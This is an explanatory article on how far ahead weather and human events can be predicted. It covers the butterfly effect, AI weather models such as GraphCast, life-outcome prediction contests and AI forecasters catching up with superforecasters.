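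Meteorologists often score a forecast using a map of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. Large weather systems show up clearly on this map. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from the average map for that date. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast unrelated to the weather scores about 0, and by convention a forecast is useful while it scores above 0.6.

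### Lorenz's argument of 1969

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the three-variable Lorenz system mentioned in the previous section. Better measurement always extends the forecast in that system, so in principle there is no fixed limit on how far ahead it can be predicted. In 1969 he argued that predictions of the atmosphere are more limited. He proposed that in a fluid with motions of many sizes, two almost identical states may become as different as two random ones within a fixed time, however small the initial difference.

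*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains how small-scale errors spread to forecasts of large weather systems. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system, which may be 1,000 kilometres across, double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the turbulent eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Motions of all these sizes affect one another, so a forecaster who measured the large system perfectly but missed the eddies would soon be wrong about the clouds, and later about the system itself.

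Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 kilometres wide and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes removes the errors at the old scale, but errors at the new one remain, and Palmer supposes that they grow twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds only 3.5 days, and the next halving adds 1.75:

7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days

Each halving of the width of the model's boxes takes about eight times as much computing, because the model then has four times as many boxes and needs time steps half as long. Five halvings would take about 33,000 times as much computing and extend the forecast to 13.8 days, and a sixth would add less than three hours.

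The butterfly became the symbol of this argument after a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He added that if one flap could, then so could every earlier and later flap. The butterfly stands for all disturbances too small to observe. Palmer and two colleagues later called the fixed barrier *The real butterfly effect* to distinguish it from the ordinary chaos of the 1963 model.

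Lorenz's argument does not prove that the atmosphere has a limit on how far ahead it can be predicted. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the exact equations of fluid flow have such a limit. Its length is also uncertain. *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* (Science News) reports that Lorenz put it at about three weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the well-known two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim add that Lorenz's 1969 model omits some processes that matter for large storms, so it illustrates the idea of a limit well but is a poor guide to its length.

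### Twin experiments

Researchers can't rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different starting state, but they can rerun a model. In a twin experiment, they run a weather model once and treat the result as the true weather. They then change the starting state slightly, run the same model again as the forecast, and measure how long the two runs stay close. Because the forecast uses exactly the equations that govern the simulated weather, all of its error comes from the starting state.

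Until recently, researchers ran these experiments with physics-based models, which calculate the weather from the equations of fluid flow. According to *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), tiny differences in these models grow first where moist air rises and forms storm clouds. They then spread to larger scales and, after about two weeks, affect even planet-wide patterns.

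Vonich and Hakim summarise the main estimates. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that reducing the errors in a forecast's starting state to a tenth of their present size would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In papers from 2018 and 2020, Falko Judt used models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds. Errors in experiments of this kind level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of their random errors, and the average may keep some skill for about 23 days.

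All these figures come from models. If a model exaggerates how strongly clouds affect large storms, its twin simulations separate too early, and if it leaves clouds out, they may stay together too long. The figures also assume much better starting states than anyone has now. Palmer explains that present estimates of the atmosphere's state are already about as wrong as they can be at scales of a few kilometres. Today's forecasts fail mostly because of the small error in the large patterns, so the butterfly effect would become the main obstacle only after measurements had improved a great deal.

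### Forty years of records instead of 10³⁰

One way to forecast the weather without physics is to find a past day when the weather looked like today's and copy what followed. In 1994 Huug van den Dool estimated that this method would need about 10³⁰ years of records to work, far longer than the universe's age of about 10¹⁰ years.

AI weather models also learn from records, and after training on about 40 years of them, they now rival the best physics-based models. The network takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. For longer forecasts, it uses each prediction as the next input. The training data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. The networks therefore learn some of their physics indirectly from that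 model.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why the old estimate was so far off, including that it assumed a search for a matching day. Suppose the weather had 30 independent features, each with ten possible values. A complete match would turn up about once in 10³⁰ days. But if the next value of each feature depended on only three others, a learner would need to see 1,000 combinations for each feature, and 40 years contain about 14,600 days. A neural network can learn such general rules, and can also use what happened in one region to forecast a similar event in another.

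The estimate therefore applied to only one method, although it had seemed to limit what could be learned from records by any method. However, the networks predict extremes poorly when they are unlike anything in the training data.

### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit by asking whether any starting state would let an AI model forecast the real weather for much longer. They used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model with grid points about 110 kilometres apart. They chose 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, which was not in GraphCast's training data.

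For each start time, Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast from the ERA5 state and compared it with the weather that followed. The forecasting model is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple operations, so a computer can work out how a small change to any number in the starting state would alter the forecast's total error. They changed all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduced the error, ran the forecast again, and repeated this up to 100 times. They began with two-day forecasts and lengthened them by three days at a time until they reached 14 days.

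The adjusted starting states cut the squared error of ten-day forecasts by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. The average cut takes about 63% off the typical error. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and fitted the starting state to 32 days of later weather. These forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and still had detectable skill after 33 days.

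No forecaster could make these adjustments in real time, because they depend on weather that hasn't happened yet. The experiment shows only that suitable starting states exist. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so the observations available at the time probably could not have ruled them out. On average, the adjustments strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak, so some of the adjustment is probably a real correction. But applying the average adjustment to every starting state cut the error by only 1–2%.

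Vonich and Hakim then gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. If the adjustments had only brought the states closer to the truth, Pangu-Weather should have improved about as much as GraphCast. Its squared error fell by at most 21%, four days ahead, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the gap may arise because GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart and Pangu-Weather accepts only one, so it received half of the adjusted data. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, Vonich and Hakim had found that both models improved by similar amounts, and the difference appeared only in the larger sample.

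### How a wrong start can beat the true one

A starting state chosen with hindsight can compensate for errors in the model. Take the number from the previous section, which doubles at each step and keeps only the part after the decimal point, and suppose the forecaster's law wrongly adds 0.01 at each step as well.

| Step | True value | Wrong law, true start | Wrong law, start of 0.29 | Correct law, start of 0.29 |
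|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

The wrong law's forecast is off by 0.31 after five steps if it starts from the true value, but stays within 0.01 of the truth forever if it starts from 0.29. That start is further from the true start than 0.30 is, and it gives a bad forecast under the correct law. A forecaster who knew the later values could find it and might wrongly conclude that the system is predictable without limit.

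Vonich and Hakim ran into the same difficulty in a November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They kept the ERA5 starting states and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 start times. Changing 90,112 parameters, about 0.25% of the model, cut the ten-day error by 86%, roughly as much as adjusting the starting states had. Changing only 1,536 parameters still cut it by 71%. Very small changes chosen with hindsight can evidently alter a chaotic model's forecasts a great deal, so a close fit to past weather is weak evidence that the changes are physically correct.

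The next experiment let the program change both the starting state and GraphCast. The program accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and otherwise could change only GraphCast. The table shows how much the adjusted starting states, used on their own, reduced the forecast error over ten days.

| | Without the referee | With the referee |
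|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather | 14% | 21% |

With its own adjustments also switched on, GraphCast's error fell by 75%. More than half of its original improvement therefore seems to have come from starting states that suited GraphCast in particular. Even the remaining 31% reduction may not reflect a true correction of the starting states, because both models learned from ERA5 and may share its faults.

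Adjusting GraphCast separately for each day of the forecast cut the error further, by 87%. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer predictability limit for the atmosphere, because they cannot distinguish real correction from overfitting.

### The missing butterfly effect

AI models may also be unsuitable for studying a limit that comes from small scales. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a twin experiment with a realistic starting error divided by 1,000. The reduced error grew very fast at first in a physics-based model, as expected from Lorenz's argument, but grew slowly from the start in the AI model.

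GraphCast behaves similarly. In Vonich and Hakim's twin experiment, differences between the runs shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from the third day. At that rate, each thousandfold cut in the starting error would extend the forecast by about ten days. Twin experiments with such a model would therefore suggest no fixed limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted.

In their 2026 paper, Selz and Craig tested several more AI models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some seemed to, but the fast growth of small errors came from numerical noise in the computer rather than from the simulated weather.

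*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng et al., 2026) reports a related pattern in nine AI models run for two simulated years. FourCastNet's values began to grow without bound after eight or nine days, and GraphCast's after 9 to 15 months. Aurora and SFNO, which both remove noise from their input, stayed realistic almost throughout. Aurora produced plausible weather when the researchers started it from a picture of a cat. A model that removes this much noise will also remove the small differences in starting conditions that grow into different weather in the real atmosphere.

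However, realistic output over such periods is not a forecast. When Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora the weather of 1 January but set the date to 1 June, its output shifted to typical June weather within days.

### What coarse-grained training data leave out

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attributed the missing butterfly effect to the training data. To test this, they first trained one network on ERA5 to predict the next day's weather and an identical one to predict the previous day's. The first network's predictions were useful up to 9.1 days into the future, and the second's up to 6.5 days into the past.

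Predicting the past like this ought to be practically impossible. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences in the atmosphere, so a model running the weather backwards has to make them grow again. This also makes tiny errors grow explosively, fastest at the smallest scales. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the equations of a simple chaotic system backwards, the calculation soon diverged. The network's success suggested that it had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

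The likely cause is coarse-graining, meaning the data leave out small or fast motions, or some variables altogether. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, and many AI models train on snapshots 6 or 24 hours apart, so a thunderstorm can form and dissipate between two of them.

To test this explanation, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used another system invented by Lorenz, whose equations they knew. It has 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones for small-scale motion. They trained 12 networks of the same design, half to predict the future and half to predict the past. Some networks received only the slow variables and others received all the variables, at intervals of one, five or ten of the steps used to solve the equations.

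| | Slow variables only, longest interval | All variables, shortest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the slow variables | Accurate | About seven times worse |
| Predictions of the past | Skilful | Blow up |
| Growth of tiny errors | Steady | Very fast, like the butterfly effect |

In the true system, the fast variables determine how quickly errors grow in the slow ones. In the network trained on the coarsest data, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly. The network had learned how small motions affect large ones on average, so it didn't have to track the small motions and pick up their errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this is a major reason AI weather models forecast so well.

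Pangu-Weather, which has four versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, showed a similar pattern. As the time step shrank from 24 hours to 1, the model's useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0 days, and tiny errors grew much faster.

The Pangu-Weather result is harder to interpret than the one from the simple system. The 24-hour version reaches its limit in about nine steps and the 1-hour version in 48, so errors have more chances to build up in the 1-hour version. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) had already found, with a much simpler network, that a single step to the target day gave better forecasts than many small steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that the 1-hour version behaves unphysically near the poles, and they do not claim that its fast error growth is the real butterfly effect.

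The simple system helps to separate the two explanations. Networks given only the slow variables mostly failed to show butterfly-like error growth even at the shortest interval, so the missing small-scale data mattered, and short steps alone were not enough to produce that growth.

### Four models that forecast probabilities

The models in most of these tests give a single forecast. Newer ones produce many possible forecasts, and developers train them to make the spread of those forecasts match the real uncertainty, so they might treat small errors more realistically. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four of these newer models in September 2026. GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and AIFS-ENS learn entirely from data, while NeuralGCM-ENS combines a physics-based core with a network for small-scale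 processes. Chen and colleagues compared 50 forecasts from each model with 50 from ECMWF's physics-based system.

In patterns about 4,000 kilometres across or larger, uncertainty grew realistically in all four models. At about 400 kilometres, the spread among the physics-based forecasts was already at its maximum at the start, as was the spread within each of the three purely data-driven models. NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of that spread, but its spread did not grow rapidly as physics predicts it should.

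The models also differed in how they moved energy between scales. In the physics-based forecasts, small motions lost energy to larger ones over time. NeuralGCM-ENS came closest to this, though it started with too little energy at small scales. In GenCast and AIFS-ENS, energy built up at small scales.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these models struggle to reproduce the first, fast stage of the butterfly effect. The evidence comes mostly from NeuralGCM-ENS, since the other three left no room for fast growth at the scale where it should appear. All the forecasts also started from 26 June 2021, which the researchers chose for its strong storms over North America, so the results might differ for other days.

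### Model worlds and the real atmosphere

| Experiment | Range for large-scale weather | What the forecast had to match | Used later weather? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather, 24-hour steps | 9.3 days | Real weather | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, middle latitudes | About 15 days | Mainly a model's own run | No |
| Judt, middle latitudes | About 17 days | A model's own run | No |
| GraphCast with adjusted starts | 27.5 days | Real weather | Yes |

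The first row is solid evidence about the atmosphere, even if the model that produced it is flawed. If forecasts made without hindsight match the real weather for nine days, large-scale weather is predictable at least that far ahead. But such forecasts can never show that predicting further ahead is impossible.

Twin experiments can suggest an upper limit on predictability, but only for the atmosphere as the model simulates it. Two models that forecast equally well today may give completely different estimates of how much a thousandfold more accurate starting state would help, as the physics-based and AI models do. Today's forecasts can't show which estimate is right, because nobody has starting states that accurate.

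Vonich and Hakim argue that the month-long GraphCast forecasts are evidence against Lorenz's limit. If small-scale errors overwhelmed the large patterns within two weeks, a coarse model should not be able to follow the real atmosphere for a month from any starting state. They suggest that small and large scales may be only weakly linked, in which case the AI models' lack of a butterfly effect would not be a fault. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also caution that disagreement with a physics-based model doesn't by itself prove an AI model wrong.

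Vonich and Hakim adjusted about 10.8 million numbers in the starting state for each forecast, already knowing the weather it was meant to predict, and most of the benefit disappeared in a second model. The argument would be strong if the starting states came from observations. Two to three weeks is still the best estimate of the limit for large-scale patterns, though it rests on physics-based models that nobody can yet check against reality at such small starting errors. To challenge it convincingly, researchers would need to find better starting states without hindsight and show that they improve forecasts from several unrelated models.

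The limit also depends on what is being forecast. Kieu gives a limit of one or two days for rain from individual storm systems, and one to three days for the strength of a tropical cyclone that has reached its peak. GraphCast's grid in these experiments was too coarse to represent thunderstorms, so the 27.5-day figure doesn't apply to them.

### From two weeks to two months

Forecasters call the period from about two weeks to two months ahead the "predictability desert". By then the starting state of the air has lost most of its influence, but slower influences, such as ocean temperatures and soil moisture, do not yet dominate. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) argues that many AI models waste effort here by trying to predict every point on the map. Most of that detail is unpredictable, so their forecasts become smooth and little better than the long-run average. The paper proposes predicting a few slow,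 large-scale patterns instead, because these are where forecasts can still have skill.

Forty years of weather records contain few examples of patterns that take months to develop. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) addressed this by using one AI weather model to generate more than 10,000 years of artificial weather, then training a second model on it to forecast weeks ahead in a single step. After adaptation to real conditions, the second model was about as good as ECMWF's own system for this range, and its forecasts improved with more artificial data. The artificial years gave the second model far more examples of what the first had already learned, but added no new observations of the atmosphere.

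## Prediction contests on lives and world events

Meteorologists can estimate how predictable the weather is by rerunning a model of the atmosphere from a different starting state. Nobody has a comparable model of a child's schooling or an election, so researchers estimate their predictability by holding contests. Entrants predict either outcomes that the organisers know but keep hidden, or events that have not happened yet.

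### What a plateau can show

One researcher's poor predictions may result from a poor method, but if many teams using different methods all stop at about the same accuracy, the data probably contain little more that current methods could use.

The best result in a prediction contest proves that its level of accuracy is possible, but only suggests that nobody could do better, because the entrants may share a weakness. For example, a hundred teams could all fail to read an RSA-encrypted message that a better method would decode. Teams may also have too few examples to learn from, or may all overlook the same way of combining the facts.

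### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known contest about people's lives, held in 2017. The contest used data from a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The data came from interviews with parents, teachers and the children, and from tests and home visits.

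The 160 teams had to predict six things about each family when the child was 15. These were the child's grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the family's material hardship, and whether the family had faced eviction, the main carer had lost a job, or the main carer had taken job training. The teams could see the outcomes for half the families and train their models on them. The organisers kept the other half for scoring, using

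R² = 1 − (model's total squared error / total squared error from always guessing the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it is 2.5% smaller.

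The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than this model, and many were worse.

Different techniques led to similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. All the teams tended to predict poorly for the same families, especially those whose children had unusually high or low grades. Part of this similarity comes from the scoring, because a model that finds little useful information scores best by guessing close to the average. Weak models therefore make similar predictions regardless of what information they missed.

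The scores for yes/no outcomes are also hard to compare because some outcomes are more common than others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 21% of the carers in the training data had lost a job, but only 6% of the families had faced eviction. Salganik and colleagues claim to have measured predictability only for these six outcomes, with these variables and families.

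### Why the predictions missed

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction. They divided a model's expected error into two parts:

expected squared error = variance of outcomes among people with identical data + average squared gap between the prediction and the true average for such people

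The first part is irreducible error, which is irreducible only when predictions are limited to the variables in the study. The second part is learning error, which better methods or more examples can reduce.

One girl, Bella, had a stable early childhood. Her father then died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. All this happened after the last data that the teams could use. Three other cases show how different the missing facts could be:

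| Child | Predicted average grade (out of 4) | Actual | What the data lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | That term he did his online schooling in the basement, where he often played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and relatives gave her a home and her mother a job |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | She and her mother fought physically, but the worst answer the survey offered was "not very close" |

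These are all missing context that a more powerful model could not have worked out from the survey. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. But the interviews don't show how much accuracy the missing facts would have added, because people can usually explain an outcome afterwards, and many children who lose a parent still get good grades.

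Learning error was probably large too. There were about 84 million pairs of variables, and the teams had outcomes for only 2,121 families. Suppose the interaction between one pair explained 1% of the variation in grades. If the variables were otherwise unrelated to grades, more than 300 useless pairs would appear to explain at least as much by chance. More families would help to identify the right pair. More variables could reduce the irreducible error, but they would also create more pairs that seem useful only by chance.

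*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) takes the teams' shared errors as evidence that some people are intrinsically hard for any algorithm to predict. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a book on machine learning, also considers it plausible that lives are inherently unpredictable over six years, but mentions missing survey answers as another problem. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that whether an outcome is predictable depends on what information the forecaster has. The interviews support their point, since anyone who had looked into Charles's basement that term could have made a better forecast than the 160 teams.

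Yan and Rahal also argue that nobody can know when all reducible error has been removed. That is too pessimistic if researchers have separate evidence about how much chance is involved, as they do for births.

### Later tests on life outcomes

In a 2024 contest, 147 researchers used data from 2020 and earlier to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 had a new child between 2021 and 2023. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*. One part of the contest used a detailed survey, and the other used official records on the whole population, including income, housing, education and family ties.

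The organisers scored each entry with F1, which combines recall, the share of actual new parents that the model found, and precision, the share of its predicted parents who really had a child:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Survey | Official records |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in the training data | 987 | About 4 million |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
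| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the survey model's F1. But that model also made smaller errors when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. Its main advantage was that the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. A model that used only those answers scored 0.64, and only 38% of the entries beat it. The official records covered thousands of times as many people but did not include their intentions. Adding more people would not have helped much, because accuracy barely improved beyond about 100,000 training examples.

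Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulating people whose chances of having a child depended only on their age, whether they had a partner, and whether they wanted a child. The simulation randomly determined the month in which a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy succeeded, and whether contraception failed. A model given all three facts about each simulated person still made mistakes, and its score is the ceiling in the table. The ceiling is a range because it is uncertain how many births result from failed contraception.

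The ceiling is only an estimate. Medical data might predict some of what the simulation treats as chance, and the simulation leaves out other surprises, such as couples separating. But the estimate is based on research into reproduction, so it doesn't depend on how well the entrants did. The gap between 0.76 and a ceiling of at least 0.86 suggests that better information or methods could still improve the forecasts.

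The six outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge might have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the selected model was no better than guessing the average.

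The most predictable outcomes were mostly those that change slowly or follow a regular pattern, such as the parents' marriage (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). The selected models beat a single-variable model by a median of only 0.01. For height, the gain was 0.29, but adding a second variable, the child's height relative to others at age nine, was enough to match the complex model.

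Cantrell and colleagues didn't test the newest methods, some of which use knowledge from outside the data. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes life events in ordinary language and gives them to a language model that has already learned about work, education and health from a large amount of text. This addresses learning error by reducing the number of people the model needs to learn from, but it could not have supplied the information about Charles's basement.

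### Scoring forecasts of world events

Contests on world events usually ask for probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a government will fall by June. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

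Suppose there are ten questions, and eight of the events happen. Someone who always says 80% scores 0.16. Someone who always says 99% scores a worse 0.20 or so, because the two confident mistakes add more to the score than the eight near-perfect forecasts take off. No other single probability would beat 80%, so to do better, a forecaster has to tell the events apart. Giving 90% to the eight that happen and 40% to the two that don't would score 0.04.

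In a contest about future events, the answers can't be in a model's training data. *ForecastBench* (2024), a continuing test of AI forecasters, uses only questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In its first results, the best language models did worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

### AI catches up with superforecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued against treating AI as a potential superintelligence. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In an interview with the EFF, a digital rights group, Narayanan gave two general reasons why AI would rarely be much better than human professionals. In some fields, such as medicine, the limit is what anyone knows about the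 world, and in others people already perform about as well as possible.

AI forecasters improved quickly after that. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench has two kinds of question: dataset questions, generated automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and market questions, taken from websites where people bet on events or forecast them. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions.

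The institute interpreted the results as parity rather than a win for AI. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall gave a p-value of 0.41, which is not good evidence of a difference.

In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, the questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction, and what the price of Brent crude oil would be. Forecasts score better the longer they stay close to the truth, which may favour AI because it can revise every forecast daily without getting bored. The human entrants also may not have been the world's best forecasters.

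Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could still be right, because neither result shows AI clearly beating a team of trained people with good tools. But the 2024 gap has closed on these questions and AI is still improving, so the prediction looks much less likely to hold than it did in April 2025.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity result. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound. ForecastBench compares current AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in July 2024, and adjusts statistically for the difference in questions. The superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments have shown that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned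 a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

ForecastBench also gives entrants a strong hint by showing them the prediction market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

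Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score an entrant would get by submitting that price. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
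| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was clearly better after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison was somewhat harsh on entrants, because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price they saw. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. That argument is unconvincing for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions.

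The superforecasters saw the price too, so supplying it doesn't make the comparison unfair to people. But most of an entrant's score can then come from other people's work. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI predicted the US central bank's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. According to its own explanations, the AI had relied heavily on trackers of market prices.

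Good Judgment contrasts this with its own forecasters, who were certain of a rate cut in September 2025 when the market's probability was in the low 90s percent. They were right, but their Brier score on that question was better by less than 0.01, so it would take many such cases to show that their judgement is better than the market's.

### Questions outside the contests

Ordinary forecasting questions are about whether something will happen, but a government deciding on a policy needs to know what would happen if it adopted the policy. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported in 2026 that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought that AI had since improved but was still worse than top superforecasters.

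Even a good conditional forecast may not show what causes what. If a bad economy makes voters turn to the opposition, an opposition victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. The hospital records had the same problem, where the drug seemed to save lives because doctors gave it mostly to resistant patients. The institute is testing forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens.

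Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and AI then solved one before the year ended. One explanation is that forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works badly when a field is changing quickly. Forecasts over decades are even harder to check, because the Metaculus Cup looks only about four months ahead and current AI systems are too new for anyone to have tested how well they forecast events many years away.

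### How much room is left

If people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI will level off slightly above them. Daniel Reeves expects this, partly because of *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study he wrote with Goel and other colleagues, which compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sports and film results. According to Goel's summary on Messy Matters, also titled *Prediction Without Markets*, the betting market for American football predicted final scores only 3% more accurately than a three-parameter model. For films, the market's advantage was about 6%. The film model used only the number of web searches for a film and the number of screens showing it, according to The National's *The truth about the wisdom of crowds*.

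Markets combine the knowledge of many people who lose money when they are wrong, so if they can hardly beat a three-parameter model, there may be little left to find. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that the percentages make the gains look smaller than they are. The percentages measure the reduction in root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), and this error stays large in any field with a lot of chance. Suppose one team in each match has a 60% chance of winning. Someone who knows which team that is has a root-mean-square error of 0.490, only 2% lower than the 0.5 of someone who always says 50%, even though the first person knows everything there is to know about the odds.

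In one of the sports comparisons, the market's gain over the simple model was half as large as the gain from knowing the two teams' records. Alexander adds that sport is a poor guide to other events, because leagues would lose their audience if results were easy to predict, so they use rules such as salary caps to keep teams evenly matched.

He also compares how much forecasters improve on always saying 50%. In the sports study, the markets' Brier score was better by 0.04, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, who deal mostly with geopolitics, were better by 0.13, so the sports figures don't carry over to geopolitics. The gap is weaker evidence of how much forecasters can still improve, because easy questions also widen it. Anyone can give a low probability to the United States bombing Canada next month, and a contest full of such questions would produce a gap of nearly 0.25 without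 any skill.

To guess where AI might level off, Alexander uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If AI improved on the best people by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If it beat the best human team by as much as that team beat ordinary superforecasters, it would reach 65. These are analogies, since the size of one improvement doesn't determine the size of the next. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans.

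Ordinary human forecasters, at least, seem to have been well short of the limit. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Skill therefore made forecasts useful about five times further ahead, but the next improvement may not be as large. Some uncertainty about world events is surely irreducible, perhaps partly because of chaos in the brains of the people who decide them, but nobody has measured how much of it is irreducible.

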